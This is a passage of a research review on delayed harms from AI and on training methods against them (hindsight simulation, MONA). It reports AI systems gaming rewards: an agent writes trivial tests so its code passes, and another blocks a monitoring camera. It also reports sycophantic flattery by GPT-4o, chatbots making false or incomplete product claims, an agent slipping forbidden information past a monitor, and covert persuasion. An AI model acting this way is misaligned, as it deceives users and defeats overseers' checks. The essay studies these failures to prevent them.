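Each of these studies measures how many growths were found, but patients care about whether they later get cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports a large analysis of US health records in which AI-assisted colonoscopy was associated with nearly half the earlier rate of interval cancers (those diagnosed between scheduled examinations). If AI caused that drop, the benefit of using it might easily outweigh a modest loss in doctors' skill without it. But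 the analysis compares AI-assisted colonoscopy with earlier practice, and other things may also have improved since then.

### AI-written code

A programmer can see immediately whether AI-written code runs, but the harm from messy or insecure code often appears later, when somebody has to change it or an attacker finds a weakness. Programmers call these delayed problems technical debt.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend later. It had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with AI and some without, and the AI users took 30.7% less time at the median. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of about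 the same quality, whether or not the solution they received had been written with AI.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It estimated Cursor's effect by subtracting the change over time in the comparison group from the change in the adopters. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. Further modelling suggests that the extra warnings and complexity then slowed the projects down.

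These results can both be right. Borg and colleagues studied a single handover of one feature, written with late-2024 tools. He and colleagues studied months of accumulated changes, many of them made with Cursor, which can edit dozens of files at once. However, He and colleagues could not randomly assign projects to use Cursor, and teams that adopt it may be about to change in other ways too.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced individual code flaws by running automatic checkers before and after each of 302,579 changes made with five AI assistants in 6,299 public projects. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems were untidy code, and the assistants removed slightly more of these than they added. But they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

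The researchers then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the problems were still there. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). Steady fixing would have left a smaller share of the older problems, so people seem to fix a problem early or leave it for a long time, although the older problems also came from earlier tools.

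Liu and colleagues did not run the same analysis on human-written code, so their figures can't show whether AI leaves more flaws behind than people do. They also checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were not real. Even a real security flaw may never lead to a break-in.

### Dependence on chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The 981 participants used ChatGPT in different ways and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about eleven a day each. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

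People who spent longer talking to the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. These effects were small, and they are hard to interpret because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that every participant in the four-week trial used a chatbot. Without a group that didn't, the trial can't show whether changes in loneliness over the month came from the chatbot or would have happened anyway.

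*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, who were surveyed twice. Of the 439 who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using the service. Continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with people. Those who used the service most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later, but those who used it mainly for companionship were not. This is some evidence against the simple idea that people who want company from a chatbot become unable to leave. But the participants had chosen to use Character.AI, so cause and effect are hard to separate, as in the trial.

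### Covert persuasion

A chatbot that slipped a small argument into many conversations might change its users' opinions too slowly for them to notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a purpose-built chatbot and 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Everyone used the chatbot normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the topic at the end.

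Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Covert persuasion would be a slow harm only if its small effects added up, and there was no sign that they did. Weekly surveys showed no upward trend. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet they were no more persuaded. The effect may fade within days. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey, and about 0.06 among those who had one in the last week. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the groups may differ in other ways. But in a separate test,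 where the chatbot praised social media, the shift in opinion also shrank, from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later.

The effect was weak partly because people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. A company could train the model to persuade or make it bring up the subject more often, but that would be easier to notice, and participants already rated the covert version as somewhat more biased. Velez and colleagues add that even one point could matter in a close election.

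### Where the time goes

The table shows the delay for each of the four harms on the same scale used earlier for asbestos, CFCs and DES. The delays cover only measured effects, and several entries are rough judgements.

| Possible harm | Latency | Detection delay | Tracing delay | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill in colonoscopy | up to 3 months for detection rates, years for any cancers | about 3 years (2022–2025) | unfinished, as studies disagree | waits on tracing |
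| Flaws and complexity in code | none for flaws, 2 months or more for slower work | seconds with a code checker | short if records mark AI changes | hours to more than 9 months |
| Dependence on a chatbot | weeks | weeks, if someone surveys users | unfinished, as cause and effect are unclear | waits on tracing |
| Covert persuasion | probably a day or less | long without an experiment or audit | short once someone compares the chatbot's replies | probably short |

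The response takes longest for code. On the first day, a free program could have flagged any flaw that Liu and colleagues found after nine months. In December 2024, an AI assistant on one project added a request to an outside service without setting a time limit, and this flaw was still there when the study ended. By the definitions used earlier, such flaws are hidden rather than late, and a firm could catch most of them by running a checker before it accepts the code.

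Loss of skill and dependence take the longest to trace to a cause. Researchers have measured a fall in detection rates in Poland but don't yet agree that AI caused it. Loneliness is even harder to trace because it is common and has many causes. DES was traced quickly because the cancer it caused was so rare in young women that a cluster of cases stood out. A chatbot that made a million users slightly lonelier would produce no such cluster.

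The main problem with covert persuasion is detecting it. No user can notice a shift of one point, and even with 2,566 completed final surveys, Velez and colleagues could only just distinguish their result from zero. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many people, or more than 10,000. Auditors could detect covert persuasion much more cheaply by asking a chatbot the same questions every week and watching for changes in its answers.

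### Limits of the measurements

None of the harms in the table has been shown to take years to appear, whereas the sealant's took twelve. But these studies were unlikely to detect such a delay. The two chatbot trials lasted four and eight weeks, fewer than 5% of the code flaws that Liu and colleagues tracked were more than nine months old, and the colonoscopy studies covered less than four years. None of them could have detected an effect that begins in the fifth year of working with AI.

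Longer studies would have another problem, because the product changes while researchers measure it. Cursor gained an agent that could work through whole projects in November 2024 and made it the default in February 2025, in the middle of the period He and colleagues studied. They checked that results were similar for projects that adopted Cursor before and after these changes. Over ten years, such a check would have to cover dozens of quite different products under one name. A short experiment avoids this problem, but its results soon go out of date. Borg and colleagues ran theirs in late 2024, and by the time they published it in 2025, developers were already taking up autonomous coding agents.

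Comparison groups that don't use AI are also becoming hard to find. Borg and colleagues think their experiment may be one of the last with a large sample of developers whose habits AI had not yet changed. The comparison projects in He and colleagues' study probably used some older AI tools. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* describes earlier research in which 89 people chatted with an AI every day, while the 60 in the comparison group were told to use the internet and AI as they normally would.

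The Polish figures show how much the choice of baseline can matter. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appears to add 2.9 points. But their rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before they ever used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may come from a similar decline in the group working without AI. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it is only a suspicion that doctors did worse with AI than before it arrived. A trial that starts after everyone has adopted AI can't detect a harm that adoption has already done to both groups. Detecting it would require some hospitals, firms or schools to go without AI for years, or at least to adopt it later than others and record how they performed beforehand.

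### Collecting reports after release

Experiments test for harms that researchers have already thought of, but users may notice others. In April 2025, for example, after about a week of complaints on social media, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that users need a proper system for reporting such problems, since social media mostly draws attention to those striking enough to go viral.

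One proposal would let anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience with it. An administrator, which could be the developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body, would pool the reports over time and look for patterns. It would decide beforehand which patterns will lead to action, such as a return to an earlier version. The proposal is based on the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Each report in that system names the vaccine, the batch and the symptom, and officials investigate if a symptom turns up more often than it would by chance.

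Pooling data from many places can reveal an increase too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose the residents of a block of flats normally make four complaints of headaches a year, and this year they make six. Chance often causes a difference of that size, because a count that averages four typically varies by about two. If residents of 100 such blocks make 600 complaints instead of 400, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, because a count that averages 400 typically varies by only about 20.

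Unlike the system Dai and colleagues propose, existing collections of AI incidents mostly gather news stories about all kinds of AI systems, so they can be used to count types of event but provide little information about how one product behaves. Anthropic's Clio tool sorts large batches of conversations with Claude into topics, which can reveal unexpected uses, but it does not collect people's reports of whether anything went wrong. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like theirs in mainstream use for AI in mid-2025, although the EU's AI Act and other rules already called for monitoring after release.

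Skumanich and Kim propose watching for patterns in a system's output, such as sudden jumps in volume or an invented persona that persists across many conversations. To protect privacy, their framework does not follow individuals from one session to the next, so it could not show whether the people who relied on a chatbot in its first year were worse off in its fifth.

User reports can also miss slow harms, because a person has to notice that something is wrong and suspect the AI system. That is easy when a chatbot gives alarming advice but much harder when a doctor's diagnostic skill has declined over several years. In the sealant example, the tenants with headaches probably wouldn't know the purchasing agent existed, so a reporting system would help only if it also collected complaints made to doctors and landlords.

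## Feedback before the outcome, and feedback after a simulated outcome

People who rate an AI system's advice straight away have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. A rating based on this guess is *foresight feedback*. For example, if customers rate a shop's chatbot before their television arrives, the chatbot can earn a high rating either by finding one that suits them or by convincing them that an unsuitable one will do. Training on these ratings rewards both equally.

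*Hindsight feedback* is a rating the overseer gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Simulation is attractive for slow harms because the overseer can see a simulated outcome within the feedback window, even if the real one would take twelve years.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

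OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before its release, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that supplied the new reward, so this one was unlikely to expose a fault in those ratings.

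The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI could notice the fault within days because flattery is visible in the answer itself. Any consequences for people who acted on the flattery could have taken much longer to appear, and OpenAI's account does not measure them.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. But *Position* points out that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, and that these are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs.

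### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give evaluators hindsight without waiting for the real outcome. A *world model*, a program that predicts what will happen next, simulates the result of the user's decision, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing that result.

The theory starts at the moment when the user has finished talking to the AI. Let z be the user's state of mind and s the state of the world, which includes facts such as whether a television has an 8K screen. The user then acts, and events unfold for N further steps. The user's utility is the same discounted sum of rewards as in textbook reinforcement learning, with each reward measuring how well one step suits the user's real preferences. Let EU(s, z) be the average utility for a user with state of mind z in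 a world in state s. The two values are then

Foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σₛ w(s) × EU(s, z)

Here b(s | z) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability the world model assigns to s. The AI's words can change b, so they can raise the foresight value without improving anything for the user, but they can't change w if the world model never receives the conversation. The user's state of mind still affects both formulas through EU, because advice is supposed to affect what people do.

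For example, suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and there is a 30% chance that the cheapest one is 8K. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot says the cheapest television is 8K, the customer becomes 90% sure of it and buys. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value, using a world model with the correct odds, is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the chatbot says it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Foresight feedback therefore favours claiming that the television is 8K, while hindsight feedback favours admitting ignorance.

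### From conversation to rating

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping and about choosing restaurants and online courses. Each shopping round went as follows.

1. The chatbot received a list of three products, with a price and eight features for each. Some features were marked as unspecified. The customer could not see the features but had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.
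2. A language model played the customer and asked the chatbot for advice.
3. The simulated customer bought one of the products or nothing.
4. The world model supplied the outcome, such as whether the purchased television met the requirement.
5. An evaluator compared this service with that of a second chatbot and chose the better one.
6. Training adjusted the chatbot towards the kind of service that the evaluator preferred.

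Training on immediate feedback omits the fourth step. In most of the experiments, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B served as customer, world model and evaluator, while the chatbots being trained were two much smaller models. Each setting provided 10,000 training comparisons.

The team used two training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the usual RLHF steps, in which a reward model scores new answers that the chatbot writes during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and adjusts the chatbot to favour the preferred answers in a fixed collection.

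### Results with simulated customers

The researchers could calculate the true value of each purchase because they had written the product lists. They scored it as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scored 1.

After PPO training on immediate feedback, one of the chatbots earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71, meaning that its customers would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. Under DPO, hindsight feedback also lowered satisfaction and raised utility, from −0.51 to 0.18. Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO than under DPO, perhaps because PPO lets the chatbot keep trying new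 ways to raise satisfaction. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, examined how training on immediate feedback changed chatbots' answers. When the product list gave no information about the feature a customer wanted, the share of answers that claimed the product had it rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the list showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's own probability estimates, which the researchers measured separately, had not worsened to match, but its answers mostly stopped reflecting them. This matters for late harms because false reassurance was most common when information was missing, and information about a product's effects in twelve years is usually missing on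 the day of purchase.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

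| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these chatbots by their immediate ratings would have found almost no difference and might have released the worse one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how good the purchase was.

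The experiment is good evidence that immediate ratings can hide bad advice, but weaker evidence about slow harms. The participants bought nothing real, and half of them finished in under five minutes, so their hindsight came soon after their choice. The missing 8K screen was also in the chatbot's product list from the start, so anyone who checked the list would have found it. By the definitions used earlier, that makes the fault hidden rather than late.

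The chatbot trained on hindsight also learned to omit information, because a simulation that leaves something out can reward an AI for leaving it out too. In most of the experiments, the evaluator saw facts only about the product the customer had bought. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only one that qualified, and left out a $770 model that also had adjustable racks. The customer was satisfied because the simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper option.

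### When the world model is wrong

An AI might learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulated facts, because errors in those facts don't depend on what it tells the user. If the world model puts the chance of an 8K screen at 50% when it is really 30%, the error is the same whether the chatbot exaggerates or tells the truth. In one test, the small model behind the chatbot also served as the world model, in place of the large one. Its simulations were less accurate, but utility after PPO training was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large model and −0.71 for immediate feedback.

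The argument covers what the AI says about an option, but training can still favour options that the world model overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the cheap sealant is safe, an agent can earn high ratings by ordering it and describing it honestly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows how general this problem is. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one strategy above another that is actually better. It proves that, when an AI can choose from a continuous range of strategies, any world model whose ranking differs from the true ranking is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. Restricting the AI to near-optimal strategies does not remove the problem. Rewarding real or simulated outcomes may also encourage multi-step reward hacking, an objection discussed in the next section.

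The independence argument has a second gap. The simulated customer and the evaluator both read what the chatbot writes, so the chatbot can learn to exploit their weaknesses. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent that did this while training with a language model playing the user. The agent's scores stayed high with that simulated user but fell with others, because it had adapted to that user's quirks. Making the simulated user's replies more varied reduced the problem.

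Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people. In ten scenarios, with 30 participants each, its preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging, but consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. The study with 200 people is more reassuring, because real customers also did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight.

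### How far ahead to simulate

A simulation that stops too soon misses whatever comes later. Liang and colleagues proved that if it covers N steps, the error in comparing two strategies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but only because discounting makes distant events count for less. At a discount of 5% a year, everything after the first 90 days carries almost 99% of the total weight, and everything after year twelve still carries 56%. To capture most of the sealant's effects, the simulation would have to run well beyond twelve years.

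Longer simulations have a different problem, because small errors build up from step to step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far ahead it is safe to plan. Let δ be the largest error in the probabilities that the world model gives for the next step, and let ε be the largest mistake in ranking that the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The safe horizon is

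H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps, where a discount factor of γ counts as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. If ε = 1, which is one step's maximum reward, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A world model whose probabilities are off by up to one percentage point has a safe horizon of 11 steps. With one step a month, that is less than a year. A horizon of twelve years, or 144 steps, would require δ to be no more than about 1 in 20,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many simulators may do better, but nobody could check that degree of accuracy for chemistry that nobody has observed over twelve years.

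An experiment with simulated shoppers found a similar limit in practice. *ShopMind* (2026) predicts a shopper's next action by simulating what might follow from each option, and compares the results with real records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Looking two steps ahead made the predictions clearly more realistic, but looking further added little and slightly worsened several measures, possibly because errors accumulated.

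### Longer-horizon versions

Other teams have extended the idea of simulating consequences, though none of the studies described here independently repeats the shopping experiment. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards each reply according to how a simulated conversation goes afterwards, which encourages the model to ask useful questions early. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. This supports rating a reply by its consequences, but the simulation covered only a few turns of conversation.

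*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) projects consequences much further ahead. A language model lists events that might follow from a piece of advice, then events that might follow from those, and labels each as likely to occur within days, months or years. It then identifies groups that the most serious events would affect and describes their probable concerns. The model that gave the advice uses these descriptions to revise it, and developers can train that model to produce the revised version directly.

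Sun and colleagues had a language model write 100 requests that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm, and a person checked them. Their method was more than 20% better than the alternatives at recognising these requests. On three existing safety tests, a language model acting as judge preferred the method's answers more than 70% of the time on average. Many of the requests in those tests are openly harmful, so recognising them doesn't require long-range foresight. The judge also rated the text of the answers, not the results of following the advice, which nobody did.

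Their one historical test used the Volkswagen emissions scandal. An imaginary engineer asked for help with software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The model at first gave instructions, but after simulating investigations and public anger, it advised strongly against the plan. The researchers removed names and dates so the model would not simply recall the case. But the model was trained on text written after the scandal became public, so the test can't establish whether it would have predicted the consequences beforehand. In the faulty chains of events the team examined, 71.6% of the errors were causal, meaning one event did not plausibly lead to the next.

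*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) compares simulations with what really happened. The system reads a proposed change to a product or policy, simulates how different groups would react, and recommends whether to go ahead, revise, delay, limit the change to some groups or add safeguards. In a test on 50 real changes, AI judges found that the simulated groups had raised 67% to 90% of the concerns that the public later raised. But the full system was so biased towards predicting disaster that its recommendations matched the real outcome no more often than random guessing among the five options. Listing plausible harms seems to be much easier than judging which will happen.

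### Simulating the sealant

Suppose the building firm uses a world model to simulate the fifteen years after each order, and an evaluator rates the order after seeing the simulation. If the world model has access to a memo by the manufacturer's chemist about the toxic breakdown, the simulated rooms become toxic in year twelve, and the evaluator gives the order a low rating on the day it is placed. A person could catch the problem in a single order by reading the memo, but the world model can apply the memo to thousands of orders that nobody has time to check. The firm should give the world model the manufacturer's documents rather than the agent's summary of them, because the agent could otherwise earn better ratings by leaving out the memo.

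If an ageing test would reveal the harm but nobody has run one, the simulation's prediction is only a guess. A language model might predict harm because similar materials break down in damp rooms, which would be a good reason to order the test. But a simulator that predicts harm too often would raise similar concerns about safe products. Suppose half of all sealants are harmful, and the simulator predicts harm for 80% of the harmful ones and 60% of the safe ones. The probability that a flagged sealant is harmful is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%, barely above the 50% base rate.

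If the sealant breaks down through a reaction that no chemist has described, the simulation shows no harm in any of the fifteen years. The toxic sealant gets a high rating, and the firm may trust that rating more than its old 90-day ones because it appears to cover the period when the harm occurs. Repeating the simulation would not help, because every run would use the same incomplete chemistry. A simulation of CFCs in 1930 would likewise have shown safer refrigerators and an intact ozone layer.

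## Rewarding predicted usefulness and never the outcome

Training an AI on outcomes, real or simulated, rewards it for whatever makes those outcomes look good to the overseer. An agent that takes many steps can find ways to get a good rating that nobody wants or notices. The building firm's agent might learn to book its day-90 inspections for dry weeks, when leaks are hard to see. The timing wouldn't look suspicious, and every good rating that followed would reinforce it.

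*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way of training agents that removes this reward. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, has an overseer score each action by how useful it seems likely to be later, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. The paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step* hacking, one undesirable action earns a high reward. In *multi-step* hacking, the high reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. MONA targets only multi-step hacking.

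The method builds on approval-directed agents, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. An approval-directed agent picks the action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, whereas a goal-directed agent picks the one it expects to achieve its goal. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the worry that if goal-directed machines become as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as human goals do.

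### The two objectives

At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of rewards described earlier,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which here starts with r₀, the reward for the current step. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single number, A₀, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the current action improves the agent's prospects:

r₀ + A₀

Suppose the firm rates jobs out of 10 and does not discount later rewards. If a dry-week inspection raises the rating from 6 to 9, ordinary training credits the booking with 3 extra points. Under MONA, the booking earns only the score the overseer gives it on the day, so the 3 points never count towards it. An overseer who sees no advantage in a dry week will score it the same as a booking for any other week.

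RLHF on single replies already works much like this. MONA makes a difference for agents that take many steps, because ordinary training uses a reward at the end to reinforce every earlier step. A MONA agent can still learn long plans, provided the overseer can see why each step would help.

### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, and the reward and approval for that action, but no later state or reward. Their proof uses a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities it affects. The agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that training maximises for that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, later rewards don't count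 towards the current action, so these paths disappear.

The team acknowledges that this leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer immediately. The theorem also concerns the incentives that training creates, and a trained model may behave differently. Earlier training could have given it a character that leads it to pursue long-term schemes anyway. It could also arrive at a multi-step hack by chance if each step looks good. The team considers such accidental hacks much less dangerous than training that actively searches for them.

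*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, describes another way short-sighted motives could produce far-sighted behaviour. An agent faces two buttons. One ends the episode and gives the agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 points to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that cares only about its own score would seem to do best with the first button, but it may press the second if it expects the agent in the next episode to reason as it does. It would then lose 1 point in the hope of receiving 10. The successive steps of a MONA agent might cooperate in the same way, even though training never rewarded them for it.

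### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then wrote the program, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

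Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the program's score count towards the choice of tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that the agents had not written.

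To see why, suppose that varied tests and repeated tests both score 0.9 for correctness, which adds 0.09 to the reward, and that the program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the repeated ones. Under ordinary training, varied tests earn 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 and repeated tests earn 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so training favours repetition. When MONA trains the choice of tests, both kinds earn 0.09, so the agent has no reason to cheat but also no reason to write varied tests. The MONA agent probably wrote varied ones because the model already tended to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MONA removes a bad incentive, but weaker evidence that an overseer's foresight can supply a good one.

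An experiment with loan applications had a similar result. Ordinary training taught an agent to slip forbidden information past a monitor, and MONA did not.

### A camera that the agent can block

The team studied longer sequences in a game on a 4 by 4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move, up to a limit of 50 moves. A camera points at the hole and ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. A cheating route of 15 moves would earn 1.85 points, compared with 0.94 for an honest route of 6 moves.

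The researchers calculated how promising each position was for an agent that pushes in one box and stops. They used these values as the approval of an overseer with foresight, sometimes adding random errors to imitate poorer judgement. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. The horizon is one step in MONA and the whole game in ordinary reinforcement learning.

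With perfect foresight and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box as intended. With longer horizons, it became more likely to cheat by blocking the camera. When the approval contained errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task reliably. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it cheated less than with very inaccurate approval.

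When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. The safe horizon therefore depends on how complicated the hack is, which developers can't know for a hack they haven't discovered. The team recommends a cautious estimate.

Another test started with an agent that always cheated. Training with MONA stopped the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from trying the hack in the first place.

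In all these runs, however, the approval was based on knowledge of the right behaviour, and its errors were random. Overseers are likely to share mistakes about a slow harm. If they all believe that a toxic sealant is safe, they will all overrate it, and no horizon shorter than twelve years will correct the error.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. In the original team's released data, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

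These training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made the agents competent or taught them to exploit the classifiers.

### Foresight or hindsight

Liang and colleagues recommend almost the opposite of MONA. Their chatbots gave better shopping advice when evaluators saw simulated outcomes. Both teams accept that an AI can mislead an overseer about the future. The argument for hindsight is that the AI's words can't change the facts in a simulation if the simulation never receives them.

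Farquhar and colleagues are more worried that an overseer will misjudge an outcome even after seeing it, because something important is hidden from view. If training rewards outcomes, an agent will learn whichever sequence of steps produces the best-looking result, even if no person understands it. A single step is usually easier to judge, and developers can use other methods to catch flattery and lies within it, such as giving human raters help from AI. The team therefore considers it safer to reward predicted usefulness when training future systems much more capable than people.

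The evidence comes from a further version of the loan experiment. The agent summarised each application, and a frozen model (one that training no longer changed) read the summary and made the decision. The approval the agent received depended on how well that decision scored. The agent quickly learned to word its summaries so that the forbidden information swayed the frozen model. Reward hacking across the two steps returned, even though training was still short-sighted.

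Whether this counts against hindsight simulation depends on which parts of the simulation can read the AI's output. In the shopping experiments, the world model supplied the facts without reading the conversation, but the simulated customer read it and then chose a product. The frozen loan model also read the agent's words and made a decision, so it corresponds to the customer. Keeping the world model separate doesn't stop the AI's words from influencing that decision. No design could remove this influence completely, because a simulation that received neither the AI's words nor the resulting decision would produce the same outcome for good and bad advice.

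Liang and colleagues could reply that influence over the customer is welcome when the outcome score is right. A chatbot that steers someone to the best television should be rewarded. In the loan experiment, the score favoured decisions based on forbidden information, so the obvious remedy is to correct the score.

Farquhar and colleagues could answer that MONA is meant for faults developers can't correct because they haven't noticed them. The dishwasher example from the shopping experiments supports them. The chatbot learned to leave out a cheaper dishwasher because the simulated outcome never revealed the omission.

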